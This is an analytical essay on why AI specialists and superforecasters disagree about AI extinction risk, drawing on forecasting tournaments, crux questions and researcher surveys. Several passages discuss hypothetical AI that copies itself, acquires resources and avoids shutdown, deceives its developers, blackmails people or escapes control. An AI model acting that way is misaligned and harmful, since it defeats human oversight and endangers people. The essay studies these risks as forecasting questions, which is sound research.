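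The claim looks better on an absolute scale. Measured by entropy, a forecaster at 16.8% has about 26 times as much uncertainty to resolve as one at 0.25%, so 1% of the maximum is a much larger expected change in belief. Converting the scores with these group averages is only a rough guide, but it suggests the experts would learn more than the superforecasters from every question, including about nine times as much from the administrative disempowerment question and three times as much from the pathogen question. This mostly restates the gap in probability, because someone who thinks extinction from AI is a real possibility has more to learn about it than someone who has nearly ruled it out.

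The gap in probability would also remain after several alarming developments. In a follow-up in early 2024, seven of the superforecasters considered combinations of four events: administrative disempowerment, feasible extinction-level pathogens, a shutdown of a power-seeking AI, and AI accidentally killing more than a million people without an effective response. If all four happened, their estimate would rise almost elevenfold, to about 10%. The experts' average was already 17% before any of these events had happened.

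### How far to trust the scores

With at most eight raters in one group and six in the other, one person can change the result. Without the answer from the superforecaster in the worked example, the superforecasters' average for administrative disempowerment falls from 3.55% to about 0.5%, below the experts' average, and the question no longer ranks first for 2030. The superforecasters' lead on the 2030 questions nearly disappears too, at roughly 0.7% to the experts' 0.6%. One expert with an unusually strong view also raised the experts' average for administrative disempowerment, though the other experts generally rated the question well.

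McCaslin and colleagues defend averaging in such answers because one unusual opinion among eight people may represent a real faction in a larger population. That is reasonable in general, but this forecaster's view was unstable. In the quick first round, about two months earlier, the forecaster's answers to the same question, with identical wording, produced a score of 1.8%. The pathogen question scored highest in that round, at 43%, but its score fell to 1.2% in the main survey, after the writers had finished its wording.

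Across all the 2030 questions, the correlation between the superforecasters' scores in the two rounds was 0.03. The deep learning revenue question, for example, scored zero based on every superforecaster's answers in the first round but came second for 2030 in the main survey. Some change is welcome, since twenty minutes' thought should produce better answers than one minute's. But if the superforecasters' first ratings barely predict their own later ones, a low correlation between their ratings and the experts' is weak evidence that the two groups' outlooks really differ.

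The researchers also found no statistically significant difference between any two questions within either group after correcting for the number of comparisons. The comparison closest to significance was between the experts' 14.71% for the first question in the table and their 0.25% for failing institutions (p = 0.638). The experts' 10.19% for high investment with weak safety also looks fragile. When the researchers rescaled each person's scores to allow for people who rate everything high or low, that question scored slightly below the experts' average but was one of the superforecasters' two best.

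Averages of the separate answers can mislead too. On average, the experts gave administrative disempowerment a 37% chance and would multiply their risk estimate by 1.9 if it happened. Combining those figures with their 17% starting point in the formula gives a score of about 10%, but the average of their individual scores is 1.26%. The two can differ when few of the people who think an event likely would also learn a lot from it.

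The raters also found the task difficult. Their first answers often broke the rules of probability by rating "c happens and AI causes extinction" as more likely than "AI causes extinction", and the researchers had to ask for revisions. By the 2024 follow-up, two of the seven superforecasters had also roughly quadrupled their estimates of the basic risk, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%, which raised the group's average from 0.25% to 0.94%.

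A conditional forecast also combines what an event would reveal about the risk with how the event would change it. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study asked why experts thought a warning shot would make extinction more likely, when it might frighten governments into acting. The institute replied that very few experts had rated the question and that they may not have expected this kind of warning to provoke a useful response. It added that a similar group of worried experts would have lowered their estimates after a different kind of warning shot, in which AI killed many people or caused great damage.

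The question-writers may have added to the confusion by dropping the interviewee's condition that the response be inadequate. Raters had to decide for themselves how society would react, so a rater who expected the alarm and the response to cancel out could have given a low score.

Alexander uses elections to show that a conditional forecast may not describe cause and effect. A forecast that the economy will do badly if the Democrats win may only mean that a bad economy would help them win. He says researchers still lack a proven way to measure skill at forecasting cause and effect. The Forecasting Research Institute uses *Freeciv*, a strategy game that can restart from a saved position with one thing changed, to test how well AI forecasting programs distinguish causation from correlation.

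A larger sample would fix some of these problems, but not the one caused by how the researchers chose the groups. Every superforecaster put the risk at about 1% or less, and all but one of the experts put it at 5% or more. The study had no worried superforecasters and no experts as sceptical as the superforecasters. The differences between the groups could therefore come from working on AI, forecasting skill or being worried, and these ratings can't separate the three.

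### Who writes the questions

McCaslin and colleagues compared their 75 questions with 265 AI questions from forecasting platforms to see whether experts would choose different subjects from the public. Nearly all of the 265 came from Metaculus and Manifold, a prediction-market site. Many questions covered more than one topic, so the percentages below are shares of all topic labels.

| Topic | Interview questions | Platform questions |
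|---|---|---|
| AI capabilities and investment | 36% | 48% |
| Social, political and economic matters | 24% | 33% |
| Alignment | 20% | 12% |
| Harms from AI | 20% | 7% |

Fifteen of the 21 experts named something about alignment as one of the best warning signs of extinction, and ten named a concrete harm. All three superforecasters named concrete harms. One of the researchers then looked for existing platform questions about the 31 alignment ideas from the interviews, and judged that only two of the ideas were wholly or mostly covered. For example, platform users had written almost nothing about whether AI developers take safety seriously. A panel that took its questions from the platforms would learn much more about the speed of AI progress than about the things that worry these experts.

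The interviewers also influenced the choice of topics. By default they asked for events that would increase the risk, and they noticed that people tended to propose dramatic, unlikely events over duller, more likely ones. They suspected that their technique had encouraged this.

The superforecasters found the interview questions much more informative than the popular ones from the platforms. They rated 13 interview questions and ten platform questions, and nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten platform questions. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative (p = .025). Among those that resolve later, they were eleven times as informative, but with so few questions the difference could be due to chance (p = .10). Platform questions about AI-made films and language models playing chess scored 0.00%.

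The sceptics found the experts' questions informative, which suggests that experts were not mostly asking questions that matter only to people who share their fears. It is harder to say how strong this evidence is. The single 25% answer accounts for about a third of the interview questions' 2030 average, and without it the ninefold advantage would be closer to sixfold. The researchers had also picked several of the 13 questions because these same superforecasters rated them highly in the first round.

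The two sets of questions also had different purposes. The interviewers asked people for events that would change their estimate of extinction risk and offered money for good ones, while platform users write about whatever interests them. A team of superforecasters given the same instructions and prize might have done as well as the experts. Only three of the 24 interviewees were superforecasters, so the study can't show whether the advantage came from expertise or from the instructions.

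The experts might not have agreed that their own questions were so much better. They rated only two questions from the platforms. The Turing test bet came last of 13, but the question about AI matching humans in a broad exam came third, ahead of nine of the interview questions.

McCaslin and colleagues suggest that governments that mostly track AI capabilities and investment may rely too much on those signals, at least when judging extinction risk. The ratings in their study are less clear on this point. The exam question is about capabilities, and the experts gave their second-highest score to a question that combines heavy spending on computing with poor progress on safety. The superforecasters scored growth in deep learning revenue, a commercial measure, higher than AI deceiving its developers.

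## Why did months of debate leave the gap in place?

Months of debate in the XPT did little to narrow the gap between AI specialists' and skilled generalists' estimates of AI risk. Sharing evidence should have raised the generalists' estimates if the specialists simply knew more, and questioning by good forecasters should have lowered the specialists' estimates if they were simply biased. The organisers paid participants for persuading one another, but the Forecasting Research Institute reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active. The institute went back to a few participants in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and they mostly kept their answers, according to Astral Codex Ten.

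### What participants blamed

Some participants thought the tournament had never given them a fair chance to persuade each other. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, complained that the discussion covered too many topics too thinly. There were 59 questions, and the organisers asked each person to concentrate on at least 15. Astral Codex Ten quotes him as saying he would rather have argued about a few central points, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability.

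McCluskey found that many superforecasters suspected recent AI progress was hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely at why he disagreed. His main success was with someone who couldn't see how an AI could understand cause and effect. He pointed this person to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who studies causation, and the person began to think the problem might be solvable. McCluskey suspected that this person had other objections that the two of them never got to discuss. He also noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise among the experts he dealt with, though he saw only a small part of the tournament. If his experience was typical, the XPT was a poor test of whether specialist knowledge persuades generalists.

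Participants who commented under the institute's announcement had similar complaints. One doubted that comment threads suited such complex topics and had wanted to set up calls. Another spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics, then often waited more than a week for feedback and by then no longer remembered the reasoning clearly. This participant had a dozen teammates, most of them identified only by anonymous usernames. A reader of the full results put the dropout rate at 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts, so many experts left before the debate ended.

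Karger and colleagues offer a less flattering explanation. They think the lack of movement would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence methodically, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views when there is little risk of events soon embarrassing them. They point out that the strongest believers in AI risk gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried other people were. That pattern would also appear if people sincerely disagreed about the distant future and agreed about the next few years. The sceptics didn't move either, so any explanation based on biased reasoning has to apply to both sides.

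### A longer debate with fewer people

In April and May 2023, the institute tried again with 22 people and a single subject, AI risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree.

The 11 sceptics had all put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts from the tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI, and several had strong public records of short-range forecasting. The organisers began recruiting them through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, and expected them to put the risk above 10%. The organisers therefore chose the two groups mainly for their opinions, so the results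 are only an indirect guide to AI specialists and generalists at large.

The participants debated whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year.

For eight weeks the participants argued on an online forum and held one-to-one video calls. On the calls, each person had to summarise the other's views. The sceptics also read essays on AI risk, and most attended three question sessions with specialists, including one from Google DeepMind. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

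| Risk of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median at start | Median at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

The gap between the medians shrank from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. But the least worried person in that group still gave a higher estimate than the most worried sceptic.

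The debate itself accounted for little of the change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited how governments and the public were responding to AI that spring. One of the three went from 60% to 30%. A fourth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arose. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error.

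Ignorance of the other side's arguments does not explain the gap well either. At the end, each group listed the best arguments on both sides, and its summary of the opposing case largely matched the one its opponents wrote. People can summarise an argument without fully grasping why others find it convincing, and some participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them. But the sceptics had read the case for AI risk, questioned people who believed it and spent weeks discussing it. The concerned group worked less than half as long and had no equivalent reading list of sceptical work. The project was therefore a better test of whether learning the case for AI risk would move sceptics than of whether scrutiny would move worried experts.

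### The search for a deciding question

The organisers also wanted to know what would change people's minds later. They and the participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of which would resolve by 2030. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 questions. Participants spent about ten minutes on each question, and the organisers then asked them for about an hour's work on each of four.

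A question is most useful for settling a disagreement when two people differ about how likely an event is but agree on what it would mean. Suppose Alice puts the risk of extinction from AI at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both would put the risk at 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and at less than 1% if it didn't. They disagree only about how likely that growth is, so finding out whether it happens would settle almost all of their disagreement.

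Rosenberg and colleagues found nothing close to that. Their best crux was whether METR (then called ARC Evals), which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. They compared every sceptic with every concerned participant, and this question would reduce disagreement the most for 49 of the 121 pairs. For the median pair, it would remove about 5% of the disagreement.

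The two people in that pair, whom the researchers call Blake and Yael, gave these answers:

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance that testers find the abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

To combine their views on how likely the finding is, the researchers took the geometric mean of the two people's odds, which gives a probability of 22%. The expected gap is then 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, one point less than now. (The published figure of 5.35% comes from a logarithmic measure of disagreement. In percentage points the reduction is about 4.6%.)

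The gap shrinks in this calculation only because the two people disagree about how likely the alarming finding is. By her own probabilities, Yael should expect her estimate to stay at 22.9% on average. It falls here because the calculation uses a lower probability for that finding than hers. If both had given the finding the same probability, the expected gap in percentage points would not have shrunk. Answering short-range questions can therefore do little to close a gap when most of the disagreement is about what happens later.

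Most of the expected convergence would come from the concerned group becoming slightly less worried if testers find nothing, with its median falling from 25% to 22.8%. The median sceptic would go from 0.1% to 1% if testers did find the abilities, but saw only a 1% chance of that.

The next table gives the groups' median answers to some of the questions. The last column shows how much the answer to each question would probably change disagreement within the median pair.

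| Development by 2030 | Chance it happens (concerned / sceptics) | Risk of catastrophe if it does (concerned / sceptics) | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% | 5.4% smaller |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 0.20% | 2.1% smaller |
| AI, without permission, writes and deploys software that is better at writing AI | 10% / 2% | 30% / 0.21% | 1.6% smaller |
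| The computing needed for top performance in a major area of AI falls 100-fold within a month | 15% / 2% | 32% / 0.30% | 1.4% smaller |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% / 5% | 2% / 0.10% | 2.0% larger |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.10% | 10.3% larger |

The answer to the last question would probably widen the disagreement because the sceptics didn't care much about it. Seven of the nine sceptics who responded wouldn't change their estimates at all if the researchers became less worried. The concerned group would become much less worried if that happened, but thought it more likely that the researchers would stay worried, which would make the group slightly more worried.

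These figures depend on people knowing how they would react to events, and some evidence suggests they don't. The concerned group's median estimate was 37% when participants spent ten minutes imagining two incidents in which AI killed large and growing numbers of people. When they spent an hour on a similar question, the median was 17%, below their starting point. Concerned participants also tended to say that new policies wouldn't change their views much, yet three of them lowered their estimates that spring because of political attention to AI. The 5% is better evidence that the researchers found no decisive question than of how much opinions will converge by 2030.

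### Agreement over a thousand years

At a participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked about a wider range of harms over a much longer period. The harms were extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 on a 10-point scale, whether caused by misuse of AI, accidents or AI systems with the wrong goals.

| At least one of these harms from AI | Concerned | Sceptics |
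|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

(Each figure is a separate median, so the columns don't add up exactly.)

The sceptics thus thought severe harm from AI was almost as likely as the concerned group did, but expected it much later. Both groups also expected AI to become powerful this century. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant areas, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. For 2030, the sceptics gave AI a slightly higher chance than the concerned group did of passing a test of coding ability (70% against 65%), and twice the chance of solving novel mathematical problems (20% against 10%).

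The sceptics who gave those answers still thought AI was important. Several described themselves as worried, and one said that a 1% chance of AI killing most of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance. The sceptics differed from the concerned group mainly over how soon AI would become dangerous and what form the harm would take.

The two groups differed widely on when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world. The median concerned participant said 2045, and the median sceptic said 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics said never. The sceptics also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, for reasons such as its cost or a collective decision. The concerned group gave this a 4% chance.

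The size of the disagreement also depended on the kind of harm. The concerned group put the chance of AI deliberately causing extinction by 2100 at 12%, compared with the sceptics' 0.02%. But the sceptics gave a higher chance, 4% against the concerned group's 2%, that people misusing AI would cause a large drop in well-being. The concerned group's final median for existential catastrophe was about 170 times the sceptics', but for the wider set of harms before 2100 it was less than five times as high. In percentage points, the gap was larger for the wider set, at 27 rather than 20, and narrowed only over the longer period.

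The two groups' median forecasts for AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years were 32% and 1%, so the dispute also wasn't just about whether a few people would survive.

The two groups' agreement about the next thousand years is weak evidence that they give AI similar weight. Nobody has shown any skill at forecasting so far ahead, and a person might give 30% to almost any broad category of disaster over that period. Asking the sceptics how likely war or disease is to cause the same harms would show whether they thought AI stood out.

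### Expectations about the speed of change

Sceptics tend to see change as gradual and the world as resilient, while worried experts expect abrupt shifts, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, which summarises the interview with Karger. In the adversarial collaboration, sceptics argued that even very capable AI would leave a long tail of important tasks to people, as self-driving cars have done. They expected AI to gain physical skills later than mental ones, and businesses to take years to adopt new technology. Concerned participants replied that human-level AI would speed up AI research. They added that it could act in the world without robots by bribing or blackmailing people.

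Different expectations about how fast AI will advance don't explain the whole gap, which remains large even in scenarios where AI advances quickly. If the computing needed for top performance fell 100-fold in a month, the two groups' medians would be 32% and 0.30%. If the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070, they would be 26% and 0.5%. Ten participants thought such growth would raise the risk, eight thought it would lower it and four saw no effect. Some argued that an economy growing that fast would show that people had learned to control powerful AI.

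There is better evidence that the gap came partly from different expectations about how society would respond. Sceptics thought that people would notice dangerous AI and act before it was too late. The concerned group replied that commercial and political competition would push developers to cut corners. When growing political attention to AI provided evidence on this point during the project, three concerned participants moved towards the sceptics' position.

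### Who has to prove what

Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Sceptics thought it was the claim that AI would wipe out a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned group thought it was the claim that humans could live safely alongside something much more intelligent, because many large mammals died out after humans reached their continents.

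One concerned participant, whom the researchers call Teshi, described the sceptics' reasoning as "default-success" and the concerned group's as "default-failure". Sceptics multiply the probabilities of the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned group multiplies the probabilities of the things that must go right for it to survive. If five steps each have a 30% chance of going wrong, the risk of extinction is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. If five steps each have a 90% chance of going right, the chance of survival is 0.9⁵, or 59%, which leaves a 41% risk. Cautious-looking numbers can therefore produce estimates as far apart as the two groups' medians. Both calculations can also mislead, because the steps are unlikely to be independent. An AI able to escape human control would probably be better at the later steps too, and a society that handled one danger well would probably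 handle the next one better.

Sceptics also distrusted long theoretical arguments. Blake said that "whenever theory hits reality, reality usually overwhelms theory". The sceptics objected mainly to instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all seek resources and try to avoid shutdown, because these help with almost any goal. They accepted that this was possible but saw little evidence that it was likely. Blake asked who would bother to hunt down every last cockroach on Earth. The concerned group replied that an AI could kill people without hating them, perhaps by using up the resources they depend on, much as humans have reshaped most of the land that other mammals lived on. Wesley, one of the concerned group, denied that the argument was long, saying that people are trying to build something powerful enough to kill everyone and don't know how to control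 what it would want.

The sceptics' answers to the crux questions suggest, to some extent, that they want demonstrations more than theory. A theoretical solution to alignment would cut the concerned group's median from 25% to 2% but leave the sceptics' at 0.10%. The sceptics' median could still fall, since a collapse in AI investment would halve it to 0.05%. A finding that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown would raise it tenfold from 0.10%.

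But not every demonstration would persuade the sceptics. One question was whether there would be at least four peer-reviewed examples of AI models showing instrumental convergence. The median person in both groups thought the answer would give them no information about the risk. One sceptic had already reviewed a paper claiming such a result, and a concerned participant thought it would be easy to produce. Even after the most alarming findings in the study, the median sceptic's estimate would rise only to about 1%. The sceptics' demand for evidence explains why theory didn't persuade them, but not why so much evidence would raise their estimates by so few percentage points.

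Trust may partly explain why the gap remained. Among questions resolving by 2030, the most informative one for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics would learn most from superforecasters becoming more worried, and the concerned group from alignment researchers becoming less worried. Rosenberg and colleagues think each group would probably take a change of mind among people it trusted as a sign of good new evidence, rather than simply follow its peers.

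Eight weeks of discussion produced little new evidence about the future of AI, so people who began with different assumptions had little reason to give them up. Both sides admitted that their methods could fail, since theoretical arguments have often predicted upheavals that never came and forecasts based on past rates of change miss real ones. Nobody has a track record on questions about 2100, so participants could not use past results to show which method deserved more trust.

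## Does working on AI raise people's estimates, or do people with high estimates choose AI work?

In the XPT, 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The movement has for years encouraged people to work on AI risk, so some of the experts probably had high estimates before they had any expertise. It is harder to tell whether the work then raised their estimates, because no known study has tracked the same people from before they entered the field.

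### Immersion, selection and learning

One possible explanation, immersion, is that working on AI raises people's estimates without teaching them anything. Specialists think about AI every day, so its most striking successes and failures come to mind easily. Many also have careers that depend on a theory about where the technology is heading.

Selection would produce the same gap even if working on AI changed no one's estimates. People who think AI will matter a great deal are more likely to study it, to be hired by people who agree, and to answer a long survey about it. A third possibility is that specialists know something about AI that generalists have missed.

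If W₁ is the average estimate of people who work on AI, W₀ the average the same people would give if they had never worked on it, and G the generalists' average, then

W₁ − G = (W₁ − W₀) + (W₀ − G).

The first bracket is the effect of the work, and the second is selection. Suppose specialists average 3% and generalists 0.4%. If the specialists would have said 2% in some other career, the work accounts for 1 percentage point of the gap and selection for 1.6. But nobody can observe W₀, which is the 2% in this example. The first bracket also combines the effects of immersion and learning, so even a perfect measure of it would not show whether the work had informed people or misled them.

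The three explanations do predict different patterns:

| | Immersion | Selection | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| New recruits | Close to outsiders | Already high | Close to outsiders |
| Estimates over a career | Rise with exposure | Stay level | Follow the evidence, up or down |
| People who leave the field | Drift back down | Keep their estimates | Keep their estimates |
| Accuracy on AI questions | Errors mostly on the high side | Depends on their original views | Better than outsiders' |

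Financial interest can affect people's estimates in different ways. An engineer at an AI company gains if people believe that AI will be powerful, but not if they believe it will be deadly. A safety researcher's funding depends on people believing that it might be deadly. Self-interest could therefore lead both to exaggerate the size of AI's effects, while leading the engineer to give lower estimates of the danger than the researcher.

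Knowing why AI specialists have higher estimates would not settle whether they or the generalists are right. Someone who went into AI in 2010 because she expected neural networks to become powerful is a clear case of selection, but her expectation was correct.

### How much meetups could explain

The difference in meetup attendance could, in principle, account for the whole eightfold gap in the XPT's medians for AI extinction. In an extreme case, everyone who had been to a meetup would give an estimate above their group's median, and non-attenders in both groups would have the same spread of estimates. Only 14% of non-attenders would then be above the experts' median, while 45% would be above the superforecasters' median. Individual estimates ranged over many powers of ten, so the two medians could easily differ by a factor of eight.

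The real effect must be smaller, since some people who go to meetups are sceptics. The 42% also covers experts in every field, so the share among AI specialists may differ. A better test would compare only the experts and superforecasters who had never been to a meetup.

Even that test could mislead, because attendance doesn't only reflect selection. Some experts may have gone to their first meetup because of their job, and others may have become worried by talking to people there. Becoming worried that way is a kind of immersion, though in a community more than in a technology.

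LEAP's organisers reweighted respondents' answers only to match their invitation list, which could not correct for who had entered the AI field.

### Researchers who have hardly thought about the risk

Surveys of ordinary AI researchers avoid some of these problems because most respondents do not work on risk. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the largest series, with 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. The project summed up the latest round as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought" in the full title of *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

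In 2023 AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 15% took the survey. Its *FAQ* on its methods reports the median estimate of the chance of human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, as 5% on three versions of the question and 10% on a fourth. The median has been at least 5% in every round of the survey.

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 68.3% of the researchers surveyed thought superhuman AI was more likely to turn out well than badly, though 48% of those optimists gave at least a 5% chance of something as bad as extinction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. Selection into AI research may therefore raise estimates of AI's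 power more than estimates of its danger.

Critics suspect that worried researchers were more willing to respond to Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024). A commenter on the survey argued that researchers who weren't concerned about AI risk may never have opened it. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part, objecting that many were written from the viewpoint of people who fear an AI apocalypse.

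Only 15% of those invited responded, so non-response could matter a great deal. Respondents who answered 5% or more make up only about 7% of the people invited, and nobody knows what the non-respondents would have said. But the invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, so most people had little reason to accept or refuse because of their views on extinction. Dietterich's kind of refusal seems fairly rare. About 15% of those who looked at the questions, roughly 490 people, left without answering any. If all of them would have given very low figures, the median for everyone who opened the survey would be at about the 41st percentile of the answers received. AI Impacts reports that the 45th percentile was still 5%, so this group alone probably couldn't have moved the median far.

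The project also asked how much people had thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% called it a particular interest. Among those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little", the median risk estimate was again 5%. This is good evidence that the headline figure was not the result of very worried people choosing to respond in large numbers.

People who could hardly remember discussing AI risk gave the same median as everyone else, which also seems to be evidence against immersion in the subject as the source of the figure. This inference is weaker, because the 10.3% with a particular interest could give much higher estimates without moving the median of the whole sample, especially if many people answer exactly 5%. All the respondents had also worked on AI, so immersion in the technology itself could still have affected their estimates.

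A more mundane explanation is that many people say 5% when they mean a small percentage. The college graduates surveyed alongside the XPT gave far lower answers once the organisers stopped asking for percentages and added examples. AI researchers who had barely considered the question may have picked a number in much the same way. If so, their 5% reflects neither special knowledge nor the effects of their work.

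Small differences in who responds can bias the results in either direction. Women responded at about two-thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People whose first degree was from Asia were also less likely to respond, but those who did expected advanced AI 11 years sooner than other respondents and gave higher estimates of the risk. Correcting for the lower response rate among people with Asian degrees would raise the survey's estimate of AI risk.

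The surveys give better evidence of learning about timing. In 2016, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. By 2022, that date had moved only to 2060, but by autumn 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it had moved to 2047. The survey had expanded from two venues to six, but this made no notable difference to opinions. Researchers had been working on AI throughout, so constant exposure can't easily explain why their forecasts moved so suddenly.

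The respondents may still have overreacted to a few vivid products. Their estimates also depended heavily on wording. They gave a date of 2116 when asked when machines could take over every *occupation*, 69 years later than when asked about every task. Wording can't explain the change between surveys, though, because AI Impacts kept it almost the same.

### Which specialists are most worried

People who work on the dangers of AI are more worried than people who simply work on AI. An early sign comes from Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016), which surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013: participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), members of a Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited authors in the field.

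The AGI conference-goers gave an average 24% chance that human-level AI would have an extremely bad long-run outcome for humanity, and the philosophy group gave 18%. The most-cited authors gave 8% and the Greek association 6%. The first two groups had chosen to attend events about the future or foundations of AI, while the other two were included because of their citations or membership of a professional body. The difference looks like selection, although response rates also differed, at 65% for the AGI group and 29% for the most-cited authors.

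The same divide appears in more recent figures. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk gave a median 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, with no cause specified. That is five times the usual median in the AI Impacts surveys.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) examined how people who worry about existential risk from AI differ from those who don't. He emailed 1,090 people with a background in machine learning and received 111 responses. The table shows how far three groups agreed with some of his statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

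| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Technical AI researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Academics and industry staff gave similar answers, and both differed sharply from the safety researchers. The safety researchers also thought existing methods were more powerful, so they rated both AI's capabilities and its dangers more highly. Industry staff were the most inclined to call the risks overstated, as one would expect if financial interest leads people to play down the dangers of their own products.

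Judging from the published percentages and averages, the sample of safety researchers contained only seven or eight people. Most came from a single Cambridge fellowship programme to which Field also belonged, so they may share opinions that safety researchers elsewhere do not hold.

Field also found that the least worried respondents knew least about AI safety. Among all respondents, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, and 33% had at most heard of the alignment problem. He concludes that safety advocates should begin by explaining the basic concepts, which assumes that learning them makes people worry.

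Worry about AI could just as plausibly lead people to read about AI safety, since those who find the risk far-fetched have no reason to. People who know the most astrological terms probably believe in astrology more than average too, but that isn't evidence for astrology. The adversarial collaboration is a better test of Field's assumption because its sceptics studied the case for AI risk. They hardly changed their estimates afterwards.

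People with more general technical knowledge were not more worried either. The safety researchers in Field's study were slightly less familiar than the other participants with the harder machine learning concepts. If understanding how AI works were enough to reveal the danger, the safety researchers would probably have been more familiar with them.

Specialists' views on the pace of progress also vary with where they work. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies were.

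Learning on the job is a more plausible explanation for high estimates here than it is for extinction, because company researchers may see things that academics cannot. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to keep more of their best coding and research systems to themselves. But people who expect explosive growth also have more reason to join a company that is trying to bring it about, and its employees hear the idea constantly.

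One insider's account seems better explained by learning from the work than by immersion in the field. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. One signatory, Stephanie Chan, wrote that after a decade in AI, the speed of progress still surprised her every few months, however often she revised her predictions. If immersion had inflated her expectations, progress should have disappointed her. This is one person's recollection, from a self-selected group, but researchers could systematically collect the kind of record it describes.

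### Anthropic's staff and the American public

In August 2026, Anthropic asked its own staff and US adults mostly the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of responding staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. The Korean summary *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026) gives sample sizes of 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults, and reports that the two groups had similar views of what AI could already do.

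These figures can't show how far AI specialists differ from superforecasters, because the US public is not a panel of skilled generalists and many Anthropic employees are not AI researchers. In the XPT, the public's estimates of extinction risk were well above the superforecasters'. But the survey can show that people may agree about AI today and still expect very different things four years later, so a gap like this doesn't mean that one side is ignorant of AI's current abilities.

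The two groups did differ in their own experience of using AI. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26% said it cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic staff. More than half of the staff thought AI could handle at least 80% of their current work by 2030, while 5% of US workers said the same of their own jobs. When the researchers put each person's answers into an economic model, the median forecast for US growth in 2030 was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for staff. Beliefs about time savings contributed most to that difference.

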